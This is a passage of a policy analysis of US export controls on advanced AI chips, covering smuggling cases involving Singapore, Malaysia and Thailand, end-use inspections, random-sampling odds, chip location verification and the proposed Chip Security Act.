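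In November 2026 USTR proposed further tariffs of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods, this time over excess production. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that USTR was considering as much as 25 per cent if it found the talks and Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory. Johari, who had called the agreement void in March, replied that total tariffs should not exceed the 19 per cent promised in the agreement. Washington can therefore put pressure on Malaysia over export controls even if the clause has no legal force. This pressure is limited because USTR has to justify these tariffs by the practice it investigated, and neither investigation was about chips.

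### January 2026: case-by-case review for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, and that the US government would take 25 per cent of the proceeds. BIS changed its licensing policy on 15 January 2026. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, with a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes a second. It falls within the new policy's limits on TPP and memory bandwidth, while Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds both.

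The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, and the applicant must meet several conditions. Shipments of the model to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to customers for use in the United States. If Nvidia had delivered 400,000 H200s to American customers, for example, it could send at most 200,000 to China and Macau. The exports must not delay American orders or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.

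The Chinese customer must also screen its users to prevent unauthorised remote access, and the application must describe the site's physical security. The applicant must list remote users who are located in China or seven other countries, including Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent company is headquartered in one of those countries.

An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States before export. Chips made in Taiwan must therefore go to the United States first, where officials can count them. BIS expected the change to add about 100 licence applications a year, and officials can still refuse any of them.

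The change covers only exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for reexports and for Chinese-owned buyers in other countries. The table shows how US rules treated several transactions involving the same chip between 15 January and 19 November 2026.

| Transaction | Treatment |
|---|---|
| H200s exported from the United States to a company in Shenzhen | Licence needed, with case-by-case review if the conditions are met |
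| H200s shipped from Taiwan to the same company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| H200s sent on from Malaysia to the same company | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| H200s sold to the company's subsidiary in Johor | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| H200s sold to a Malaysian-owned operator in Johor for its own data centre | Normally no licence |
| Time on that operator's H200s rented to the company in Shenzhen | Normally no licence |

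### March 2026: a worldwide permit rule, drafted and withdrawn

Ten months after abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule, the administration considered another set of worldwide controls on AI chips. Bloomberg's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), published on 6 March, reported that Commerce Department officials had drafted regulations requiring US permission for "virtually all" exports of AI chips. The rules would have given the department broad control over whether other countries could build AI data centres, and on what terms. Bloomberg added that the proposal could change substantially or never be issued.

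The draft had already gone to other US agencies for review. On Friday 13 March the website of the Office of Management and Budget, which runs that process, listed the review as concluded and the rule as withdrawn, with no reason given. An official said the text had been only a draft and discussions had been preliminary, according to Bloomberg's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

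Like the Diffusion Rule, the draft would have left smugglers no country outside US chip controls to move to. It would also have given BIS the names of chip buyers in Malaysia.

But it could also have revived the burdens on companies and the friction with partner countries BIS had complained about in May 2025. Without quotas or tiers, a new rule might have caused less offence, but officials would still have had to process applications from around the world. These problems may explain the withdrawal, though the public evidence doesn't confirm this. The rule BIS eventually issued in November 2026 required a licence for five named destination countries.

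### May 2026: Chinese-owned buyers outside China

BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 confirmed that the headquarters test still applied, so a Chinese-owned buyer in Malaysia needed a licence. This requirement was not new, but the way BIS had written the Diffusion Rule had led exporters to doubt that it still applied.

The requirement was originally in a section of the regulations on end users and covered both tiers of chip, 3A090.a and 3A090.b. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful .a chips to another section, as part of the worldwide licence requirement. When BIS stopped enforcing the worldwide requirement four months later, a seller could conclude that a Chinese subsidiary in Johor no longer needed a licence for an H100, although it still needed one for a weaker .b chip.

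BIS rejected the reading that Chinese-owned buyers needed no licence, which would have been an absurd result. The licence requirement for these buyers was older than the Diffusion Rule, so the decision not to enforce that rule had never suspended it. Careful sellers had a further clue from January 2026, when BIS wrote that it was keeping the presumption of denial for such buyers, which makes sense only if they need a licence. Still, BIS took more than a year to answer the question directly, and some companies may have bought chips in the meantime, honestly believing they didn't need one.

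The guidance allowed genuine data centre operators that otherwise followed the regulations to continue using, storing, servicing and disposing of their chips "until further notice". A Chinese-owned data centre in Johor could therefore keep its existing servers running, but would need a licence to buy more. BIS offered sellers no similar relief. It referred them to voluntary self-disclosure, in which a company reports its own possible violation, usually in the hope of a lighter penalty.

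The guidance did not mention a Chinese company that rents computing time from a Malaysian operator.

### Selling to China while policing its neighbours

The January rule raises the question of why Malaysia should search crates for H200s, or why a Chinese subsidiary in Johor should be unable to buy them, if the United States is willing to let Nvidia sell the same chips to Shenzhen.

The reasoning BIS published with the rule is the closest thing to an official statement of the policy's aim. BIS called the change necessary to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership in artificial intelligence". It said the conditions would let officials see what was being exported and keep China's computing capability from exceeding that of the United States. On this reasoning, the aim is to control how many chips China gets, which ones, and who uses them, while protecting supply for American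 customers.

This answer is reasonable as far as smuggling is concerned, because a government can consistently allow a limited trade and try to stop everything beyond the limit. A licensed sale has a named buyer, a test report and a limit on volume, all of which smuggling avoids. If smugglers could bring unlimited numbers of H200s through Malaysia, the 50 per cent cap would have little effect. Smugglers can also bring in chips such as the B200 that remain outside the new policy.

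The January rule might reduce smuggling. If BIS approves enough H200 exports and China's government lets companies buy the chips, legal H200s could draw buyers away from smugglers, as the A800 and H800 did before October 2023. The effect would be weaker for buyers who want the newest chips, and there would be none for military buyers who could not get a licence.

The reply is much less convincing for Chinese-owned data centres in Malaysia. American officials can probably learn more about a server in Johor than about one in Shenzhen, and Malaysia's government has cooperated with Washington on chip smuggling. Yet BIS reviews sales to a company in Shenzhen case by case and applies a presumption of denial to sales to the same company's subsidiary in Johor. One possible reason is that the 50 per cent cap counts only shipments to China and Macau, so sales to subsidiaries elsewhere would fall outside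 it. BIS could have solved that by counting sales to Chinese-owned buyers everywhere, and it could have applied the same tests and user checks in Johor. Its published reasoning doesn't explain why it did neither.

To buy an H200 for use in China, a company had to go through a licence application that listed remote users. Until November 2026, it could normally rent the more powerful B200 from a Malaysian operator without a licence. The rules were therefore stricter about buying the weaker chip than about renting the stronger one, which was odd if their purpose was to limit Chinese companies' computing power.

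Legal sales also make smuggling harder to prove. Before 2026, a genuine H200 in a Shenzhen warehouse was strong evidence that someone had broken export controls. Once BIS grants licences, investigators must first rule out a lawful purchase, which requires serial numbers or reliable sales records. Public opinion in Malaysia may also be a problem, because it is awkward to ask Malaysian customs officers to stop chips from reaching China while Nvidia applies to sell China the same model directly.

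The January rule changed very little for those officers, though. A licence to export H200s from California to Shenzhen does not cover a shipment from Kuala Lumpur, and BIS would normally refuse a licence for that shipment.

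## Investigations and prosecutions, 2025 and 2026

On 27 February 2025, after police received an anonymous tip, Singapore charged three men with fraud over AI servers that had gone on to Malaysia. A few days later the minister told reporters that the United States had made no request in the matter, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference with Mr K Shanmugam*. Fortune's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025) quotes him as saying "we do not know for certain at this point" whether the servers had left Malaysia again.

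That case has since grown to five people and six companies. US prosecutors have brought cases of their own, the largest involving about $2.5 billion of Super Micro servers. Three governments are investigating the cloud company Megaspeed, but none had publicly charged it with a crime by early December 2026.

### Singapore's case against Aperia

The main defendants are three companies known as the Aperia Group and their chief executive, chief financial officer and head of sales. Prosecutors allege that between November 2023 and February 2025 the three executives conspired to tell Dell, Super Micro and Asus, when ordering servers from them, that an Aperia company would be the end user (Chua, 2026, *Nvidia chips case*). The alleged scheme began in the month that BIS's second chip rule took effect and Chinese companies lost their legal substitutes for the best chips.

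Li Ming, a Chinese national who controlled a company called Luxuriate Your Life, faces charges of fraud and fraudulent trading. Police allege that in November 2023 he told Super Micro that the company would keep the servers and lease them to others, and that he posed as one of its employees.

In July 2026 prosecutors charged the three Aperia companies and Luxuriate Your Life, and charged the Aperia executives with money laundering. Police barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million (roughly US$43 million) and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts.

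Singapore brought the newest charges, 41 in all, on 13 November 2026 against Shi Bingzhe, an officer of two companies that allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia (AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips fraud*, 2026). The 41 transactions ran from May 2024 to February 2025 (EconoTimes, *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case*, 2026). If each server held eight chips, the companies would have received about 7,300 chips.

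Police allege that Shi had reasonable grounds to believe the servers were the proceeds of Aperia's fraud. They do not allege in these charges that he lied to a supplier or sent anything to China. With this type of charge, prosecutors can pursue successive buyers of the servers without proving a new lie at each sale. Each charge carries up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to S$500,000, or both.

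Press reports of the November charges mention no plea or verdict for any of the five people. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing in the case, according to The Edge Singapore.

### Why Singapore charged fraud

Breaking US chip controls is not an offence in Singapore. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) repeats that the government expects companies to take such controls into account, and will act if one uses "fraud or dishonest practices" to get around them. Chambers' *Singapore Fraud Prosecution Linked to Export Of Servers Allegedly Involving Nvidia Chips* explains that a false statement made in Singapore about where goods are going can be a crime there.

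Suppose two Singapore distributors each buy ten H100 servers and send them to Shenzhen without a US licence. Only one signed a statement promising to run the servers in Johor, because the other's supplier never asked for one. Both have broken US law, but Singapore has a much stronger fraud case against the distributor that signed. It might have no case against the other unless the servers also needed a permit under Singapore's strategic goods law or the customs papers were false.

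A false end-use statement is written evidence that a smuggler lied to a particular supplier, which may be exactly what a prosecutor needs in a country with no matching export offence. These statements do little to prevent diversion, however, because smugglers will readily sign them.

Fraud charges are weaker if the supplier's own staff knew the truth, because it is harder to argue that a buyer deceived them. Malaysia's and Thailand's catch-all controls are also hard to apply, because they depend on a link to weapons of mass destruction. A charge of false customs declaration doesn't require that link, but it can't be used when one company in Johor sells servers to another, because that sale involves no declaration.

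The table compares the main legal tools. The US penalties are those in the Export Control Reform Act and the regulations under it.

| Tool | What officials have to show | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| US criminal charge | A wilful breach, beyond reasonable doubt | Up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine per violation |
| US civil penalty | A breach, in many cases without proof of intent | About $375,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and possibly a ban on exporting |
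| Entity List | Reasonable cause to believe that a company is involved in, or poses a significant risk of, harmful activity | A licence requirement for future supplies, which BIS usually refuses |
| Fraud or money laundering charge in Singapore | A dishonest statement, or reasonable grounds to believe that goods came from a crime | Prison, fines and seizure of assets |
| False declaration charge in Malaysia | Customs papers that don't match the goods | Criminal penalties and loss of the goods |

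If ten servers worth $2.5 million in total were sold in a single transaction, the maximum civil penalty would be $5 million. That would hurt an established distributor but would matter little to a shell company that has no assets in the United States and can close.

### Criminal cases in the United States

Department of Justice (2026), a joint statement with the Commerce Department on 17 November, reports that US prosecutors under the Trump administration have charged 17 defendants in six investigations over alleged smuggling of semiconductors worth billions of dollars. It describes this as a strong record of bringing smugglers "to justice" but doesn't say how many were convicted. It also reports an eighteen-fold rise in monetary penalties compared with the Biden administration, but that figure covers every kind of export control case, so it could have little to do with AI chips.

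A Texas businessman and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025 over exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s.

In a smaller case, federal prosecutors in Florida charged four people in November 2025 with conspiring to send Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. The indictment alleged that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that law enforcement stopped two further shipments of newer chips. These chips started out in the United States, so the first leg was legally an export. US officers could intercept them before they left, which they cannot do with a server flown from Taipei to Bangkok.

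The Super Micro case is far larger than the Florida one. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker and two other people with conspiring to break the export controls. They did not charge the company, which began an independent investigation. The intermediary was reportedly a firm in Bangkok. At roughly $31,000 a chip, $2.5 billion would pay for about 80,000 chips, or 200 times the number listed as delivered in the Florida indictment.

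The Bangkok firm reportedly received servers worth $2.5 billion. That figure doesn't measure what reached China, so press accounts of "$2.5 billion of smuggled servers" overstate what it shows. Some of the machines may have stayed in Southeast Asia, although Thailand hardly has the data centre capacity to run them all.

Cases like the sale to Bangkok are also hard to prove. At the time, an ordinary Thai company could buy AI servers without a licence, so prosecutors have to use emails, messages and witnesses to show that the defendants knew the servers were bound for China or conspired to hide it. Since 19 November 2026, the same sale has needed a licence, with some exceptions. In a future case, prosecutors could start from the missing licence or from a false statement in the application, which is usually much easier to prove than what somebody knew.

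### Three investigations of Megaspeed

The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring found suspicious activity. The joint statement gives the following sequence. In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers carried out an in-person end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in the criminal investigation.

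The New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the Commerce inquiry into Megaspeed stalled after Nvidia's lawyer intervened, according to *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (Public Trust Tracker, 2026) adds that Nvidia's general counsel reportedly contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing permission from the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler. The Commerce Department responds that it acted "strictly by the book".

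The two accounts differ in tone, but both say the case moved to the Justice Department. The joint statement neither mentions nor denies the lawyer's call. It also gives no date for the handover, so it doesn't show whether the investigation lost time in the second half of 2025. Public Trust Tracker found no public charges or court filings as of 1 December 2026.

Nvidia defended its customer Megaspeed in remarks to CNBC that CryptoRank reproduces. A spokesperson said Megaspeed was "running a small commercial cloud", as US rules allowed, and cited visits by Nvidia staff to several of its sites. Nvidia could hold that view and still stop selling to Megaspeed as a precaution. But "small" is hard to accept for a company that had reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs.

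Megaspeed denies the allegations. It says it cooperated with US inspections, and it has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). A full count with serial numbers would be good evidence of where the chips are now, but weaker evidence of where they were before, because a company could move chips between sites or buy replacements before the count. The value of the census as evidence depends largely on whether the law firm publishes its results and lets US officials check them.

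In Singapore, police and customs have been investigating Megaspeed and several other companies since February 2025 over possible false declarations in server purchases. On 12 November 2026, the Ministry of Home Affairs announced that it had found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such offences (Koh, 2026, *Alice Huang barred from re-entering Singapore after providing inaccurate information to police*). The investigation of Megaspeed and six other people continues, as Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

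The finding of insufficient evidence does not clear Huang. The ministry attributed this to the limited information it had received, and it barred her from Singapore for giving police inaccurate answers. The ban may protect Singapore's reputation, but it also makes interviewing her again harder for Singaporean officers.

Malaysia is checking whether Megaspeed's local affiliate, Speedmatrix, re-exported chips. On 18 November the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said Malaysia had yet to receive evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he wanted names and shipping manifests first, saying, "We cannot simply accuse." His caution is fair to the company, but it leaves other governments to provide the evidence, although Malaysian customs should hold the export records for anything that left the country openly.

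Most people heard of Megaspeed through a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after admitting to extramarital affairs, including one with Alice Huang, and the board brought him back 11 days later. Digital Journal's *AI and spies* (2026) says Alice Huang is suspected of spying for China, while Singapore's government says it did not investigate her for espionage. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November licence rule the first policy response to the scandal. The scandal is not evidence of where any chips went. It may explain why BIS acted that month, but officials had already drafted licence requirements for Malaysia and Thailand in July 2025.

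### Megaspeed on the Entity List

On 23 November 2026 BIS moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List. According to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), three of the seven are listed under Malaysia, including Speedmatrix, three are listed under Singapore, and the other is Megaspeed's Thai company. Anyone supplying them now needs a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including items that would otherwise need none, and BIS will review applications with a presumption of denial.

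BIS cited "the significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion, which, as Bot Mutiny points out, is not a finding that diversion took place. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy Departments, and sometimes the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. No judge hears the evidence first, and the company doesn't get a trial. This makes listing a company much faster than prosecuting it, and much easier to do to a company that has done nothing wrong.

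Companies in the region had been on the list before, mostly for other reasons. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describe a batch from November 2024 that included two entities in Malaysia and one in Singapore. For the batch as a whole, BIS cited diversion to Russia, support for Russian weapons programmes, supplies to listed Chinese companies and misleading behaviour during end-use checks, but did not cite AI chips.

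Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed 17 months before the listing, so the listing probably mainly affects other businesses. A Malaysian company now needs a US licence to sell second-hand servers to Speedmatrix, as does a supplier of replacement parts. Banks and landlords may avoid listed companies even where the law allows them to do business. Malaysia promised in its October 2025 trade agreement to cooperate in restricting dealings with listed companies, but that agreement is not in force.

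The listing does not take away the chips Megaspeed already has or stop people with a similar plan from registering a new company under different owners. A front company set up for a single order often closes before BIS learns its name. The Entity List works best against businesses that have to keep buying, such as a cloud provider that needs spare parts and new chips every year.

### Suspects and evidence in different countries

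Many buyers of smuggled chips are in China, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Chinese law doesn't forbid the purchase, so local prosecutors have no reason to act. US prosecutors can charge such a buyer, but they may have to wait a long time for him to travel somewhere he can be arrested.

Intermediaries in Southeast Asia are easier to extradite because the United States has treaties with Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Such treaties generally require dual criminality, meaning the conduct must be a crime in both countries. Sending an H100 from Bangkok to Shenzhen without a US licence might not be a crime in Thailand, but lying to a supplier to get it probably is. This gives US prosecutors a reason to charge fraud alongside the export offence.

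The evidence is also spread across countries. To prove that a Singaporean buyer lied to Super Micro, police in Singapore need the orders, emails and end-use statements that Super Micro holds in the United States. In 2025 Singapore asked for information relating to Super Micro, and by November 2026 it had received only limited help, according to Koh. Super Micro had claimed to be cooperating, but Singapore's authorities contradicted this, according to the title of Prior (2026), *Singapore Authorities Contradict Super Micro's Cooperation Claims*.

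US officials have pressed Singapore and Malaysia to do more about chip smuggling, yet Singapore partly blames its failure to build a case against Alice Huang on missing information. The delay may be justified, since US investigators might not want a supplier to share documents while they pursue their own criminal case, and in 2026 they charged Super Micro's co-founder. But if the US wants foreign prosecutors to bring fraud cases, it has to give them the information they need to prove fraud.

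### How the cases came to light

The Aperia investigation began with an anonymous tip rather than a customs inspection or a supplier's report, although three large server makers had dealt with the company over 15 months. The alleged transactions continued until February 2025, the month of the first charges, so the suppliers' own checks evidently did not stop them. The Megaspeed inquiry is more encouraging because Commerce officials noticed the company through their own monitoring. However, the end-use check came about a year later, and by then Megaspeed had been buying chips on an enormous scale.

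Singapore charged Shi in November 2026 over purchases that began two and a half years earlier. The Super Micro and Florida cases also concern shipments from before 2026. Because of these delays, a rise in prosecutions this year is weak evidence of whether smuggling is rising or falling now.

A rise in detected cases might not mean that smuggling has increased. Suppose smugglers moved 100,000 chips in each of two years, and investigators found 5,000 the first year, then hired more staff and found 10,000 the next. Detections would double while smuggling stayed the same. Nobody can calculate the total from the cases without knowing what share of smuggling investigators catch, which is why estimates of the total vary so widely.

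The known cases are also unrepresentative. Prosecutors prefer cases with a defendant they can arrest and documents they can obtain, so a scheme with an American seller is more likely to reach court than one run entirely between Taiwan, Malaysia and China. Large schemes are more likely to be noticed than a shipment of four servers to Hong Kong, because they involve more people who might talk and leave conspicuous gaps between what a company bought and what its data centres can hold.

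Adding up the sums in these cases gives a poor estimate, even of the minimum amount diverted. The charges against Aperia and those against Shi may count the same servers. Singapore opened its inquiry into Megaspeed as part of a wider investigation of several companies, so some chips could also be counted in more than one case. The largest figures count what an intermediary bought, and some of those servers may still be running where the buyer said they would be. One acquittal in the Super Micro case, or a convincing inventory from Megaspeed, would change the total more than dozens of prosecutions the size of the Florida one.

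The cases are better evidence of how chips are diverted than of the number diverted. The larger cases all involve a Southeast Asian company that could buy AI servers without a licence and give the seller a plausible reason for wanting them. This pattern partly reflects where investigators have looked. US officials have focused on Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand since early 2025, and they would be slower to notice a similar company elsewhere.

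## Checking where chips are after delivery, 2025 and 2026

A US export licence names a buyer and a destination, but a server delivered to Johor can still be moved elsewhere. To check whether it is still there, officials can visit the data centre, collect serial numbers from its owner, or send the chips a signal and time the reply. BIS has relied mainly on visits. In early December 2026, Congress was close to passing a bill that would require businesses to track the AI chips they send abroad.

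### How an end-use check works

An end-use check is a visit or inquiry to confirm that exported goods are where the exporter said they would be and are used as declared. The Commerce Department's inspector general (Commerce OIG) divides these checks into pre-licence checks and post-shipment verifications. A pre-licence check can establish that a buyer in Johor exists and has a building with enough power, but only a visit after delivery can show whether the chips arrived.

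BIS picks a transaction to check, often because an application, a shipping record or a tip looks suspicious. The case goes to an export control officer, a BIS official posted to a US embassy or consulate. The officer collects the order, the end-use statement and, if possible, a list of serial numbers.

The officer then needs the host government's consent, because an American official has no power to enter a building in Malaysia. Local officials may come along, as Singaporean officers did at Megaspeed in June 2025. The officer asks to see the servers, compares their serial numbers with the list, and asks who uses the machines and for what.

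The findings go back to Washington, where BIS can close the matter, refuse a licence, open an investigation or put the company on the Unverified List, which is for foreign companies that BIS has been unable to vouch for. Sellers can't use licence exceptions for a company on that list. Host governments are free to refuse checks, but BIS announced in October 2022 that it would also add a company to the list if the host government prevented a check for 60 days, and could move the company to the Entity List after another 60.

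Inspectors need a reliable list of serial numbers to check the chips at a site. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) point out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that BIS's licence and export records show what a company has received over time, not what it has on site now. The regulations don't require ordinary buyers to keep inventory logs. Without a list, an inspector can still notice that a building is far too small for the chips a company has bought.

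Even inspectors with a complete list may be deceived. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants sent the real servers to China and set up non-working replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check the identity of everyone who shows them around, look for tampered stickers and confirm that the machines run.

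### Officers and budget

BIS's undated *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven officer positions abroad. Singapore has the only one in Southeast Asia. Two are in Beijing, two in Frankfurt, and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. The page may be out of date, because Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides* reports that the latest budget request would raise the number of officers from 25 to more than 65.

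Export control officers often cover several countries each, and dozens of countries have none, according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025). Malaysia alone has 117 approved data centre projects. An officer who visited one a week would need more than two years to see them all, and officers also check many goods other than AI chips. BIS doesn't seem to publish a count of its checks in Southeast Asia.

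The Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, up from $235 million the year before, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*. The request includes 290 more enforcement agents. In fiscal year 2025, BIS's enforcement arm had a budget of $87 million to cover every kind of controlled export, from aircraft parts to chemicals (BIS, 2026).

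Extra funding takes time to produce more inspections. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose only from 403 to 585. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even $450 million would close the gap, so they favour methods that companies or accredited private auditors can carry out, though no system for accrediting such auditors exists yet.

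### What a random sample can find

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of smuggling. Suppose that 5 per cent of the chips sold to a country are missing, and an inspector checks chips picked at random from a complete list. Each check has a 95 per cent chance of finding the chip in place, so the chance of finding at least one missing chip is

20 checks: 1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64, or about 64 per cent

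60 checks: 1 − 0.95^60 = 0.95, or about 95 per cent

The number of checks needed hardly depends on how many chips the country has, which makes sampling attractive for a small agency. But 60 clean checks don't prove that every chip is in place. Megaspeed reportedly imported 136,000 GPUs. If 5 per cent of them (6,800) were diverted, an inspector who checked 60 of the 136,000 at random would still have about a one in 20 chance of missing the diversion.

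In practice, inspectors also visit sites, and missing chips are likely to come from a few dishonest owners. Suppose the country has 100 data centres with 100 chips each, and 500 chips are missing. If every site has lost five, an inspector who checks 20 chips at one site has about a 68 per cent chance of finding at least one missing. If five sites are empty and the rest are full, a visit to one site has only a 5 per cent chance of finding missing chips, however many the inspector counts. The inspector would have to visit 20 sites for a 68 per cent chance.

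BIS can improve on these odds by going to suspicious sites first, though it then learns little about the country as a whole. Advance notice makes the odds worse, because arranging a visit with a foreign government and a data centre gives a smuggler time to borrow servers or build replicas. One Malaysian broker rented data centre space in case Nvidia came to inspect.

Avellar and Grunewald discuss a method that would come much closer to a true random sample. BIS would pick serial numbers from a register and give each owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Clustering wouldn't matter because BIS would pick chips rather than buildings, and the short deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from China in time. They suggest starting in places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

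Data centres already deal with the disruption of pulling chips out of working servers. A study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre found that about 0.45 per cent needed replacing each year. The larger obstacles are that BIS has no such register and that embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

### Timing a chip's reply

Location verification works remotely. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends an advanced AI chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its unique cryptographic key and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number prevents anyone from reusing an old answer.

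The landmark also measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the time sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = signal speed × reply time ÷ 2

The division by 2 accounts for the signal travelling out and back. Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. It could be in Johor but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, because a reply from there over fibre would take at least 26 milliseconds.

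A slow reply proves much less, because a reply after 40 milliseconds could come from Shenzhen, or from Johor over a congested connection. Using several landmarks narrows down the location, but *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) still rates the precision as relatively low. The method can tell Malaysia from China but would struggle to tell Johor from Singapore. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) notes that chips near a restricted country's border may need unusually accurate checks. Hanoi, for example, is less than 200 kilometres from China.

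The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of under $1 million to develop the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. The higher annual figure is less than the price of 50 AI servers at about $268,000 each.

Smugglers could try to fool location checks. Some systems estimate distance from typical internet speeds, so an unusually fast private line could make a distant chip look closer than it is. A landmark server that uses only the physical limit on signal speed avoids this problem but locates the chip less precisely. An attacker could also take over a landmark and falsify the times, or extract a chip's key and put it in another computer near the landmark. These attacks take more skill than relabelling a crate, so the checks would probably deter a small dealer more than a well-funded network.

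A chip can't respond while it is in a box or switched off, so the check would miss a diversion on the way to the data centre unless somebody knew the chip should have been running by then and noticed that it hadn't responded.

### Nvidia's position and the objections

In August 2025, after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about alleged security risks in the H20, the company publicly rejected building kill switches or backdoors into its chips. It has since developed software for managing data centre servers that can estimate a chip's location by timing its replies to Nvidia's servers. Avellar and Grunewald report that the location feature was due to appear first on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Customers choose whether to install the software, so a smuggler would leave it out, though an honest operator might use it to reassure a supplier.

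The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told Congress in March 2026 that mandatory tracking was "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the tracking bill, recalled the reaction of Nvidia's engineers in technical talks as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but its own software suggests that the basic technique is possible.

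Location checks can be feasible without being reliable. Export Compliance Daily's *Larger BIS Budget Would Mean More Outreach, Enforcement* (2025) reports that Dunlap, a former senior BIS agent, expected many "false positives", each of which BIS would have to investigate. Dunlap preferred better paperwork and more end-use checks. The concern is reasonable because a network fault at one large data centre could cut off signals from thousands of chips at once. Giving owners time to repair a fault before they have to report it would prevent many of the false alarms.

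Security is another concern, because attackers might exploit any new way to communicate with a chip. The check needs only an identity and a time, so it doesn't require access to a customer's data or the ability to switch off the chip. Customers would still have to trust that the software did nothing else, and publishing the code for independent review would help.

A single location check reveals little private information, since the location of a large data centre is generally known. A US government record of who owns every AI chip abroad would reveal far more, because it would show how much computing power each company has.

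The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. An end-use check in Malaysia needs Malaysia's consent, but a landmark in Singapore could check chips in Johor every day without it. If BIS made this a condition of sale, Malaysia could refuse only by doing without the chips. Washington could soften the objection by sharing the results, which would give Malaysian officials information they currently lack about chip owners. It could also offer easier licensing in return. China's government opposes the bills for different reasons. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports its protest at the plan to add them to the annual defence bill.

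### The Chip Security Act and the defence bill

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require security mechanisms on exported AI chips (Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A version that Huizenga filed in August 2025 as an amendment to another bill allowed a year (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026 (Ripon Advance, *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*).

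In June Huizenga offered a revised text for the defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). Despite the talk of tracking, this text would not make location checks compulsory. Commerce could accept any of the following, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies:

- regular audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- regular statements from a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
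- timed replies to a trusted landmark
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that the chip has not gone to a forbidden destination

The choice of methods weakens the industry association's objection, because a seller could comply through audits even if location software failed. It would also make the law's effect depend heavily on which methods Commerce chose. A statement from an American cloud company that controls its own servers may be good evidence, but one from a new company in Johor would add little to the end-use statement it had already signed.

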